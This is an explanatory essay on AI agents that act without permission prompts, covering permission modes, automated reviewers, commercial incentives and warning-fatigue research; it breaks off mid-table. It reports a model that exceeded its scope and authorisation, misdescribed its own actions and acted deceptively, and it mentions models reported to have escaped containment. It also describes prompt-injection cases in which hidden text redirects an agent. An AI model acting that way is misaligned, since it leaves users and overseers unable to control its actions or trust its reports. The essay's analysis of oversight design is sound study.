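# AI agents that act without asking: commercial incentives, safety costs and user oversight

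## What does it mean for an AI agent to act without asking?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. An agent with access to a mail account can send a bad email itself, whereas a chatbot's draft does harm only if somebody sends it. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. The index documents 30 widely used agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025.

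A tool call is a single action that an AI agent requests through a tool, such as deleting a file or sending an email. The software around the model carries out the call, so it can also pause the call and show the user a permission prompt, which asks them to allow or deny it. An agent acts without asking when a tool call runs without a permission prompt first.

Acting without asking is different from acting without authority. Someone who tells an agent to get them to the airport has authorised a car, whether or not the agent checks before ordering one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on permission settings, distinguishes the two. Its participants supervise a simulated day of an assistant's work, which includes an airport ride that the user has requested. The task requires the booking, but a participant "may still prefer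 the agent to ask first". Conversely, a user can click "allow" on overreach, which is an action that goes beyond what the request authorised.

### One trip, four arrangements

Suppose a user with a flight on Thursday morning types, "Get me a car to the airport, tell Dana I'll miss our nine o'clock, and move the meeting to Friday." The agent looks up the flight in the inbox and the meeting in the calendar. It then makes the three tool calls that matter, booking the car, emailing Dana and changing the calendar. How much the user hears about these calls depends on how the agent is set up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers all the main setups in one consumer product, so its settings are a convenient example.

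If the user approves every action, each of the three produces a prompt. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the guide to its assistant for office work, calls this Manual mode, in which the agent pauses and the user chooses Allow or Deny. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, approval is the default for mail outside the Auto mode described below, so the user can read the message before it goes to Dana. The task can produce more than three prompts if the agent books the car by clicking through a website. There, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the agent asks before each action on the page unless the user picks the button that allows everything on that site.

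That button creates a standing rule, which sets in advance whether the agent can take a given kind of action without asking, must ask first or can never do it. A traveller might allow all calendar changes but require the agent to ask before sending any email. Employers can set such rules too. In Anthropic's example, a company lets Claude search and summarise email but not send it, and staff cannot override the restriction. Standing rules are coarse, so one that lets an agent move a meeting with Dana also lets it move a meeting with twelve people and a booked room. They also apply to tools rather than outcomes. Anthropic warns that even if the user sets one tool to "Always ask", the agent may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking.

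Under automated review, a second AI model, rather than the user, allows or blocks an action before it runs. Anthropic's documentation describes how this works in Claude Code, its coding agent. First, with some exceptions, standing rules decide any action they match. Read-only actions and edits inside the working folder then go ahead, and nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model. It blocks actions that exceed the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to result from prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads try to redirect it from the user's task. When Claude Code itself sends an action for review, it removes the results of earlier tool calls so that text from a hostile web page cannot reach the reviewer directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

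All three steps of the airport trip would probably pass such a review without a prompt to the user, since the user asked for them. If a hidden line on a booking page told the agent to forward the whole inbox, that action should fail the review, although Anthropic says explicitly that the check can miss risky actions. A car ordered for seven o'clock when the user needed one at six might well pass too, because nothing about the order looks dangerous.

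Bypass mode removes both the prompts and the automated review, so an agent can send an email or move a meeting before the user knows about it. Anthropic calls this mode "Skip" in Cowork and "bypassPermissions" in Claude Code. Its documentation recommends the Claude Code version only for isolated environments, because it gives no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions. Even in this mode, "never" rules still apply, and a command that would delete the user's home directory normally still triggers a prompt or a refusal.

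Real products mix these arrangements. In Cowork the user picks a mode for the session and a permission for each tool, and the two combine like this:

| Mode | Tool set to "Always allow" | "Needs approval" | "Always ask" | "Blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | Asks the user | Asks the user | Never runs |
| Auto | Runs with no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs unless the automated check flags it | Asks the user | Never runs |
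| Skip | Runs | Runs | Asks the user | Never runs |

Under Auto, a user who set the calendar tool to "Always allow" months ago to stop a tiresome prompt has also exempted most calendar changes from the automated check introduced later. Some limits apply in every mode. In August 2026, the Chrome guide prohibited the browser agent from making purchases whatever the user's settings, so if the car had required immediate payment, the agent would have had to return to the user at the payment page.

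A sandbox is a technical boundary limiting which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. People often treat it as a fifth arrangement, but it limits what an action can affect, whereas permission modes determine whether the agent asks. For a coding agent working on a disposable copy of a project, a tight sandbox can remove much of the need to ask. It helps much less with the airport trip, because the agent has to reach outside the sandbox to the car company, Dana's inbox and the shared calendar to do the job.

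### Before, during and after

Approval lets a user oversee an agent before it acts. The user can also oversee it during its work, by watching and interrupting, and afterwards, by reading the record and undoing what went wrong. Staufer and colleagues rightly record approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops separately for each agent in their index, since a product can have any of these without the others.

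Claude Code's "acceptEdits" mode separates approval from review. The agent changes project files without prompting the user, who reviews the changes later in an editor or with a tool that shows old and new text line by line. Review may even improve, since the user sees the whole finished change instead of a series of fragments. Cowork also shows its progress and accepts new directions in the middle of a task, and the Chrome extension keeps a history of permissions.

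How much these later chances are worth depends on the action. The user can move the meeting back, though Dana will get a second notification. The user can probably cancel the car for a while, perhaps for a fee. The email is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can undo its effect with reasonable effort or expense, and a record of it only lets the user see that it was sent. Watching the agent hardly helps either, because sending takes an instant and the user can interrupt only while the agent is still drafting. So a user who gives up approval loses little control over the calendar change but nearly all control over the email.

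Monitoring an agent also depends on the user paying attention. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had eight people use commercial agents for tasks that included planning a trip. One agent let users take control at any point, but six of the eight said they were still unsure when to look. The records could also be inconsistent. In the travel task, an agent's activity list gave July 4 as the selected start date while the screenshot showed July 9, so a user who read only the list would not have noticed the mismatch.

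### Five roles for the user

The most widely used vocabulary for all this comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. Applied to the airport trip (their own running example is a research report), the levels look like this:

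1. **Operator.** The user plans the trip and does the work. The agent suggests a car company when called on, and takes no step that the user has not invoked or approved.
2. **Collaborator.** The two share a plan and split it, perhaps with the agent finding the car and the user writing to Dana. The user can edit the plan or take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the trip but comes back for preferences, such as how early to leave. The user can pause it and request changes, though there may be no way to take the controls.
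4. **Approver.** The agent returns only when it cannot go on alone: it needs a password, it has hit a failure, or it has reached a consequential action that needs a sign-off.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read an activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues attach a claim to the scheme: autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A feeble one, able only to call a calculator, has high autonomy if it churns through sums all day in the background with nobody supervising. Cowork is decent evidence for them, because a single menu choice takes the same agent from asking about nearly everything to asking about almost nothing. (There the user makes the choice, within the menu and the default that the developer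 has picked.)

The separation is less clear in the measurement they propose, which reflects an agent's capability at least as much as its design. They would run an agent on a test with no help, then add user involvement round by round until it passes a set score. The amount of help it needed would determine its autonomy level. A weak agent would need plenty of help, so it would be rated as having low autonomy even if its developers never built a way for it to ask.

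The ladder also combines things that the previous section separated. As the levels rise from operator to observer, the user loses approval and most ways of intervening at roughly the same time. Someone using Cowork in Auto mode doesn't fit a single level. They are an observer for most actions and an approver for the few that the check hands back, and they can redirect the work throughout, as a consultant would. The levels are better for describing how a product treats one kind of action than for grading the whole product. Staufer and colleagues use them more loosely still, requiring an agent to reach at least the collaborator level to be included in the index.

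### What a question costs

Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should know when to seek approval. A simple comparison of costs gives a first answer. Let *p* be the chance that an action is unwanted, *d* the chance that the user would catch it when prompted, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* the cost of interrupting. With no prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a prompt, the user still lets some unwanted actions through, so the expected cost is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, plus *c* for the interruption. Subtract one from the other, and asking is worthwhile when

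*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If one booking in 200 is wrong, and a wrong one costs $400 in missed flights and rebooking, the expected loss is $2 per booking. Asking the user to confirm a booking takes about a minute, which costs $0.50 at $30 an hour. The benefit depends on *d*, the share of errors the user catches. Asking a careful user who catches nine errors in ten (*d* = 0.9) saves $1.80, more than three times the cost of the prompt. Asking a user who catches one in ten (*d* = 0.1) saves only $0.20, and the break-even point is *d* = 0.25. These inputs are invented, but a low *d* is plausible. In a test for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

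A prompt can be worthwhile even for an inattentive user if the possible loss is large enough. If *L* rises to $5,000 and *d* stays at 0.1, asking saves $2.50. This favours asking a few questions about expensive mistakes over asking many about cheap ones.

It would favour them more strongly if the formula accounted for how prompts affect one another. The formula treats *d* as a fixed property of the user, but people who have seen many prompts tend to approve the next one without reading it. This is approval fatigue, and Feng and colleagues raise the same worry, which they call rubber-stamping, about their approver level. If approval fatigue is real, a pointless prompt about a calendar entry costs more than the fifty cents, because it also makes the user less likely to read the one about the email.

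An agent's steps also depend on one another. Zhou and colleagues trace this kind of reasoning back to earlier work by Horvitz on expected utility, but object that it handles one decision at a time, whereas an agent's early mistake spoils everything built on it. If the agent gets the date wrong, the car, the email and the new meeting time are all wrong. In their model, each step has its own chance of going right, and once a step fails, every later one counts as failed. A user who finds an error at a checkpoint goes back to the last verified step, checks forward from there until they find the fault, corrects it, and waits while the agent redoes the rest. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time. In their example, the five steps have success chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, so all five go right only about 32%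 of the time. Once the user has verified step 1, the best places to check are after steps 2, 3 and 5.

In a trial with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with the method than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The trial used a simulated agent with planted errors and had no check-every-step condition, so it shows that some intermediate checking is better than none, but not how much is too much. The model also measures only time and assumes that every mistake can be fixed by redoing the step. That assumption fits image editing much better than an email to Dana.

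Both approaches assume that "unwanted" has a definite meaning. In two of Zhou and colleagues' hotel-booking trials, the participants missed an error. The agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and it was unclear whether that was a mistake. When the user cannot say whether an action was unwanted, neither *p* nor *d* has a clear value.

The formula also leaves out the harm done when the user wrongly says no to a prompt. Suppose a distracted traveller rejects one in a hundred bookings they want, and finding another car costs $50 each time. These mistakes add about $0.50 to the average cost of asking, as much as the interruption does, and cut the careful user's net gain from $1.30 to about $0.80.

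Asking also has value because it lets the user know what the agent is doing. A traveller who approves the car without changing anything has caught no error, so the formula counts the prompt only as a burden. But the traveller now knows that a car will be at the door at six. A clear summary at the end of the task could provide the same knowledge with less burden, provided that it is accurate and somebody reads it.

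## Why do companies build features that ask users less?

The company that builds an agent decides which actions trigger a permission prompt and which setting a new user starts with, although the formula above treats a prompt as the user's own choice. During 2026, the makers of three coding agents changed their products to ask users less, and each had a second AI model review actions that the user used to approve.

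### From preview to default

Anthropic was the first to release automated review, which it added to Claude Code in March 2026 as a research preview called auto mode for customers on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* attributes the feature to a practical problem with the old default, which asked before every file write and shell command, so "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Developers had to turn auto mode on, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments.

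OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent, in April. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, and in its ordinary mode it stops for the user's approval when it needs to reach outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the change with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of which reach outside the sandbox. With manual approval, Codex would interrupt the user 720 times. With Auto-review, a separate agent approves 713 of the 720 actions and denies seven. Codex finds a safer route after four of the denials and asks the user about the other three. This is consistent with the team's general figure of roughly 200 times fewer stops.

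Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had pinned another setting. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would also start in auto mode by default the next week, on the same plans. This extended automated review beyond programmers to people who use Claude for documents, calendars and mail.

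Anthropic's advice changed along with the default. In March it recommended auto mode for isolated environments. By August, after several months of testing, it recommended that users check the agent's actions themselves only for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). However, all the figures in its announcement come from Claude Code, and the October change covers apps in which the typical risky action is sending a message or making a booking rather than running a shell command.

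Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, gained a similar feature on 10 November. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model reviews any action that the user's own rules don't decide. In a week of use inside Amazon, the rules decided about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the rest. It referred about 2% of the actions it reviewed to the user, or roughly six in every thousand actions overall. Before the change, Kiro's command-line version had asked users to approve 158 of every thousand tool calls. The two figures come from different groups of users, so they are only roughly comparable.

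Of the three companies, only Anthropic made automated review the default. Kiro's and OpenAI's users must turn it on. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese edition of a guide to its desktop app and Codex, recommends starting with a mode that asks for approval, and Auto-review appears in the app's menu only after the user enables it in settings.

### What consumer assistants still ask about

Assistants for the general public still ask for permission more often. ChatGPT can act in connected apps such as a mail account, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings that control when it must ask. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT needs permission even to read. Under "Allow read actions", it can read without asking but needs permission to change anything. Under "Allow low-risk actions", it can also make minor changes without asking, but it may ask before making bigger ones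 or refuse to make them. Under "Allow all actions", it can do everything the app supports without asking. OpenAI leaves this last setting out of the standard account-wide menu, but it may be available for individual apps. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, editing a record and making a purchase, which would cover all three steps of the airport trip.

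Some OpenAI approval cards have a button that approves both the current action and every future low-risk action through the same account. A user who only wants to add a meeting to the calendar can change the rules for months of later work with that click. OpenAI presumably added the button because people like it, but it encourages them to set a long-term policy when they are most impatient.

OpenAI has expanded what its agents can access. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* limited ChatGPT's remote browser to public websites that needed no sign-in or payment. By the August version, OpenAI had added a sign-in form, which gives the browser access to the contents of users' accounts. The browser still asks before it uses a website unless the user picks a looser setting, and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that "consequential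 actions require separate confirmation". OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists purchases and sharing personal information among the actions that need the user's approval. An earlier product, ChatGPT agent, launched with similar confirmations and some stricter limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reported that users had to supervise it while it sent email, and that OpenAI had blocked bank transfers.

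The French company Mistral uses approval requests as a selling point. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its Work agent asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. By contrast, where Anthropic's October default applies, the email to Dana is sent without asking the user once it passes the automated check, unless the user has set the mail tool to "Always ask".

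### Longer runs and more output

Anthropic quantifies the benefit of fewer prompts in pull requests (PRs), which are sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review. It says that among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the mode's users "ship about 25% more PRs".

The comparison doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Customers chose to adopt it, and those who did may already have been giving more of their work to agents. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, profiles one such user, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. He usually opens three or four sessions at once and would probably produce a lot of pull requests under any setting. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality or how long colleagues take to review them.

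Still, the size of the effect is believable. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. If each interruption lasts as long as before and output depends only on time, a 25% gain would mean that the old waits had added about 17 minutes to every hour of the agent's work. Users could cause that much delay by leaving prompts unanswered while they are away.

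Asking less saves more time when the user isn't there to answer. One evening Zhou started an agent at ten o'clock, and it ran until five in the morning and produced three pull requests. A single prompt at five past ten could have stopped it for the rest of the night. The airport calculation put the cost of a prompt at fifty cents because it took a minute of the user's time, but when the user is asleep, a prompt can also hold up the agent's work for seven hours.

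Permission prompts therefore limit a model's usefulness more as the model improves. There is little point in letting a model run all night if it can work alone for only ten minutes. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models designed for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. If every such task still needed someone at the keyboard, customers would get much less from the improvement they are paying for. Trębacz and colleagues hope to trust agents like Codex with the same permissions as employees. They say this future has not arrived, although they suggest in a footnote that the "far future" might begin as soon as late 2026.

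Asking for fewer approvals helps with shorter jobs too. Martin Emde, who works on AI tools at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that tasks spanning several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for access to another folder. He also has agents compile daily notes, unsupervised, from the company's chat and project-tracking systems. Such chores are hardly worth automating if a person has to approve each lookup.

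### Users who want fewer prompts

Companies are also responding to complaints. Giri and Raina quote several that customers posted about Kiro, including "I am really tired of approving every single request." An Amazon employee who tried the new feature on a routine job went from 15 approval requests to none.

If a company doesn't reduce the number of approval prompts, users often do it themselves. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes. One settings file gave Codex standing permission to start a second copy of itself with the protections off. These users worked for the company that makes Codex, so unfamiliarity with the product is an unlikely explanation. Other users skip approval altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions and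 13.4% of sampled Kiro sessions began in bypass mode.

For those users, automated review adds a check where there was none. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, chose auto mode because he wanted the speed of bypass mode without its exposure to prompt injection. Zhou had started building his own reviewer before Anthropic released one, because Nuro's engineers hated the prompts but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. All three companies therefore present automated review as a safety measure as well as a convenience. That argument is good for people who would otherwise have turned the prompts off entirely, but weaker for anyone who had been reading them.

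The complaints are mostly about trivial questions. In Giri and Raina's example, a user asks Kiro to fix a failing test, and it stops to ask before running the tests, before editing the file, and before rerunning the tests. The Amazon employee's 15 requests were about "basic things like `ls`", a command that lists the files in a folder. A company could avoid many such prompts with a fixed rule that allows harmless commands, without using a reviewing model.

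Even the satisfied customers Anthropic chose to feature limit their use of auto mode, particularly for messages to other people. Zhou leaves auto mode when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and he checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he doesn't want Claude acting for him when he is dealing with someone else, so he set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. Kunsman goes back to checking every tool call by hand when he works on production systems. Their habits give little support for letting an assistant email people by default after an automated check.

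### Pricing, competition and commissions

Longer runs use more computing power, and whether a company profits from that depends on how it charges. Customers who build their own software on a model usually pay by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes, so a seven-hour run brings in more revenue than a seven-minute one. Under a flat monthly subscription, extra use costs the company money unless it leads the subscriber to move to a more expensive plan.

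OpenAI sold its ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn, by the request. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, Plus subscribers had 40 requests a month, and business customers on flexible plans paid 30 credits for each request. The user's answers to the agent's questions did not count as requests, so a question used some of OpenAI's computing and earned it nothing. Scheduled tasks did count, so one that ran unattended every day would have used about 30 of a Plus subscriber's 40 requests. The Decoder reported at the launch that subscribers who ran out could buy more.

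Companies differ in whether they charge for the automated review itself. Amazon bills Kiro's customers for actions that go to the reviewing model. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the reviewer's tokens on 7 August, a week before it changed the default. This suggests that Anthropic wasn't trying to earn money from the reviewer, though it may have wanted everybody to use it. None of the launch announcements gives extra usage as a reason for asking less. The theory that companies drop prompts to sell more tokens is therefore inferred from how they charge, and it may well be wrong for flat subscriptions.

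The evidence that companies compete to interrupt users less is better, though mostly indirect. Three companies released very similar features within eight months. The Amazon employee quoted above wrote that Kiro's version "closes a major feature gap", which suggests that developers had been comparing Kiro with rival tools. Companies compete on safety too, as when Anthropic published a prompt-injection test in which Claude Code did better than Codex. Customers can also write their own reviewer, as Zhou was doing, so a company that refused to offer one might not have kept its users reading approval prompts.

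Commissions are the most speculative of these incentives. If an assistant's maker takes a cut of each purchase, it loses money whenever a prompt leads a buyer to change their mind. OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy goods inside ChatGPT. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* reported that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT might rank one higher because it offered Instant Checkout, on the grounds that this improved the user's experience. But the shopper still had to click "Buy", ChatGPT's site tools still ask before purchases, and Anthropic's browser agent could not buy anything in August. Commissions may be influencing which products an assistant recommends, but nothing in these examples suggests that they have removed a prompt.

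### The company's version of the formula

A small change to the earlier formula shows when a company would choose differently from its customer. Let *s* be the share of the loss that falls on the company, through refunds, lost subscribers or legal liability. Let *r* be the share of the interruption's cost that reaches it, through complaints and cancellations. The company gains from asking when

*s* × *p* × *d* × *L* > *r* × *c*

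For the careful traveller, a prompt prevents an average of $1.80 in losses and takes $0.50 worth of time, so it is worth having. A company that bears 10% of the losses saves only $0.18 from the same prompt. If the company also bears the full $0.50 cost of the interruption, it drops the prompt even though the user would want it. It would keep the prompt only if it bore more than about 28% of the losses.

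A small *s* creates a conflict only when interruptions hurt the company more than losses do. If the company also bears only 10% of the interruption's cost, it compares $0.18 with $0.05 and keeps the prompt. But there are reasons to expect interruptions to hurt it more. Users meet prompts every day, and the company can count them. A wrong booking is rare and comes to light later, and the user may blame the car firm. This argument rests on plausibility, since the companies' announcements give no estimate of either share.

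Companies can fairly reply that few users are as careful as this traveller. If *d* is 13.6%, as it was for Anthropic's paid testers, the prompt saves the user only about 27 cents and costs 50 cents, so both the user and the company should want it removed. But the company influences *d*, because it decides how many prompts people see and how clearly they describe the action. If it bears a tenth of the losses, it gets only a tenth of the benefit from designing a prompt that people will read.

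The same calculation helps explain why the companies added a reviewing model instead of simply removing the prompts. If the reviewer catches 89% of bad bookings, the share of dangerous commands that auto mode blocked in Anthropic's experiment, it prevents an average of $1.78 in losses per booking without taking any of the user's time. A company that bears a tenth of the losses saves about $0.18 per booking, so it comes out ahead if the reviewer costs less than that to run. The 89% is doubtful, though, because a reviewer that is good at stopping destructive commands could still miss most of the booking errors that the traveller would have caught.

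A commission would make asking slightly less worthwhile for the company. If the company earns $4 on each car and the traveller wrongly rejects one good booking in a hundred, the prompt costs it an average of about four cents in lost commission on good bookings and two cents on bad ones. Its gain from asking then falls from 18 cents to 12. With these invented numbers, the company's share of the loss matters far more than its commission.

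Some losses fall on people other than the user or the company. If an agent sends a client's medical details to the wrong person, the client suffers, but neither the user nor the company counts that harm when deciding how often the agent should ask, unless somebody can make them pay for it. A user who is free to choose may therefore also choose too few prompts.

A company's choice of default settings has a wide effect because many people never change them. Since August, Claude Code has asked fewer questions by default, and users who want more have to change a setting. In June 2026, about half of its active command-line users had not written any rules of their own to allow shell commands, even though they were being asked dozens of times a day. Users of a general-purpose assistant are probably less inclined to explore the settings than programmers are. That would make the October default more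 consequential than the August one, at least per user, but Anthropic's announcement has no figures on how many people switch back.

### Customers with more bargaining power

An AI company bears more of the loss from an agent's mistake when the customer is a large employer, which can cancel hundreds of subscriptions at once if an agent mistakenly deletes its database. When Anthropic changed the default in August, it kept auto mode opt-in for Enterprise customers and for those who reach Claude through its API (the interface for other companies' software) or a cloud provider, "giving admins time to review the change". Individual subscribers got a notice in the product. OpenAI does not offer the "Always allow" button on its app prompts to people whose employer manages their workspace. It also released ChatGPT agent to Enterprise customers with it switched off.

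These precautions do more to keep the employer in control than to preserve the prompts. Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise customers too, within about a month of the August announcement and after notifying their administrators. Garner Health had already made it the default for all 550 employees. Such buyers seem to want the power to choose the setting and good records of what the agents do. Magnussen said it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own automated workflows without telemetry, meaning automatic records of how people use the software and what it does. An individual subscriber can also choose a setting, but has no security team to compare the options or study the records.

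### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled a major launch in September 2026 partly because its model did not stay within its authority. OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and Codex for more complex tasks without human assistance, according to a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had become less lazy but fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it described its work to the user. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than the previous one and in some cases did not accurately disclose its actions.

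Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model would go beyond the original request without checking back for directions. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations and tried to use external tools in unsafe ways.

The model's failing was closely related to its appeal. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today, reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is no use for overnight work, but a very persistent one may treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get around. Trębacz and colleagues had described the same pressure in April, when they explained why Codex's reviewer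 is separate from the agent that does the work. Inaccurate reporting by the agent makes the problem worse, because a user who no longer approves actions depends on the agent's account of them.

So a company will sometimes give up a launch rather than ship an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's reasons are less clear. It announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a flagship model, and Jain spoke of "an extremely high bar" for anything that reaches users. But OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Kanchwala reports that since July two of its models had escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for developers, and that another had accessed Australia's health system database. The company had paused some of its training the week before, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump in Washington.

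Another serious incident in those weeks would have badly hurt OpenAI, so the company would probably have borne as large a share of that kind of loss as it ever had. Everyday mistakes don't create comparable pressure. If an agent books a car for seven o'clock instead of six, one traveller may miss a flight, and the company that built the agent may never hear about it.

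## Do permission prompts protect users?

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it, understand what the agent is about to do and refuse when something is wrong. The companies that now show fewer prompts argue that many users have stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) attributes this to approval fatigue. Researchers found much the same thing with phone apps, consent forms and web browsers long before AI agents existed, but they also found that most people obeyed some warnings.

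### Earlier research on warnings

When someone installed an Android app in 2011, the phone listed the permissions the app requested, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list during an installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Yet a fifth of the laboratory group could describe in detail cancelling an installation because of the list.

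In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied the wording and look of a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it, presumably because they were used to licence agreements that left them no real choice. Users can therefore bring the habit of clicking "accept" to a dialog they have never seen.

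Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured how quickly such a habit forms. They built an app store and had 102 students choose and install three apps every weekday for three weeks. Some apps asked for alarming permissions, such as deleting the user's photos. The students had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, and the instructions warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. At first they turned down 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same turned down 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance turned down 76%. The students saw only about five warnings a day, whereas Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of decisions in response to Claude Code's prompts.

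Browser warnings were much more effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports data on more than 25 million warnings shown during ordinary use of Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through only 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23% of Chrome's. SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm that a connection is private and leads to the right website. Users clicked through these more often, 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

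One likely reason for the difference is that nearly every malware warning pointed to a real danger, while many SSL warnings were caused only by badly configured websites. Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error more often and faster than the others, which Akhawe and Felt take as a sign of fatigue.

Agent prompts are less likely to protect users than either kind of warning. A browser warns users when it detects a possible problem, but a coding agent that asks before every command also asks before routine ones, such as running tests. Nearly all of its questions have the same answer, so users have good reason to expect that the next one will too.

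### Better prompts

A warning's design can change what people do even when it doesn't improve their understanding. For *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote Chrome's SSL warning in plain language, made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". After Google released the new version, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. Few people understood the new text any better than the old, and the team attributes the increase to the visual emphasis on the safe choice.

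Agent prompts cannot easily use the same approach, because refusing most of an agent's requests would prevent it from doing its job, whereas stopping is nearly always a safe response to a browser warning. The user has to tell good requests from bad ones, which takes information that many prompts leave out. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some show only the question "Allow this action?" Even a programmer may struggle to judge a raw command, because it does not show what will happen to the user's files, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out.

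Permission prompts protect users better when they include the missing information users need to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report, and the agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

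The team asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
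| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of reorganising them is uncertain, because with only 20 people per design the last step could be due to chance. The last design also took about 17 seconds longer to answer than the first. That adds 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 prompts, so a company could hardly use it for every command. The volunteers also had much more reason to look closely than people who see a bad request once a month, because half the requests they saw were bad.

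### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that users became more careless, because a better model makes fewer requests worth refusing, and some users who hated the prompts had dropped out of the figure by switching to auto mode or bypass mode.

Anthropic sees these rates as a sign that many people approve by reflex. But consider a user who answers 1,000 prompts, one of which is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who cares only about danger approves 999 of them, or 99.9%. By that standard a 97% approval rate is suspiciously low, and most of the refusals must have some other cause, such as a command that is harmless but not what the user wanted. Quite different users can have the same approval rate:

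| User | Prompts approved | Chance of stopping the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only what is dangerous | 99.9% | 100% |
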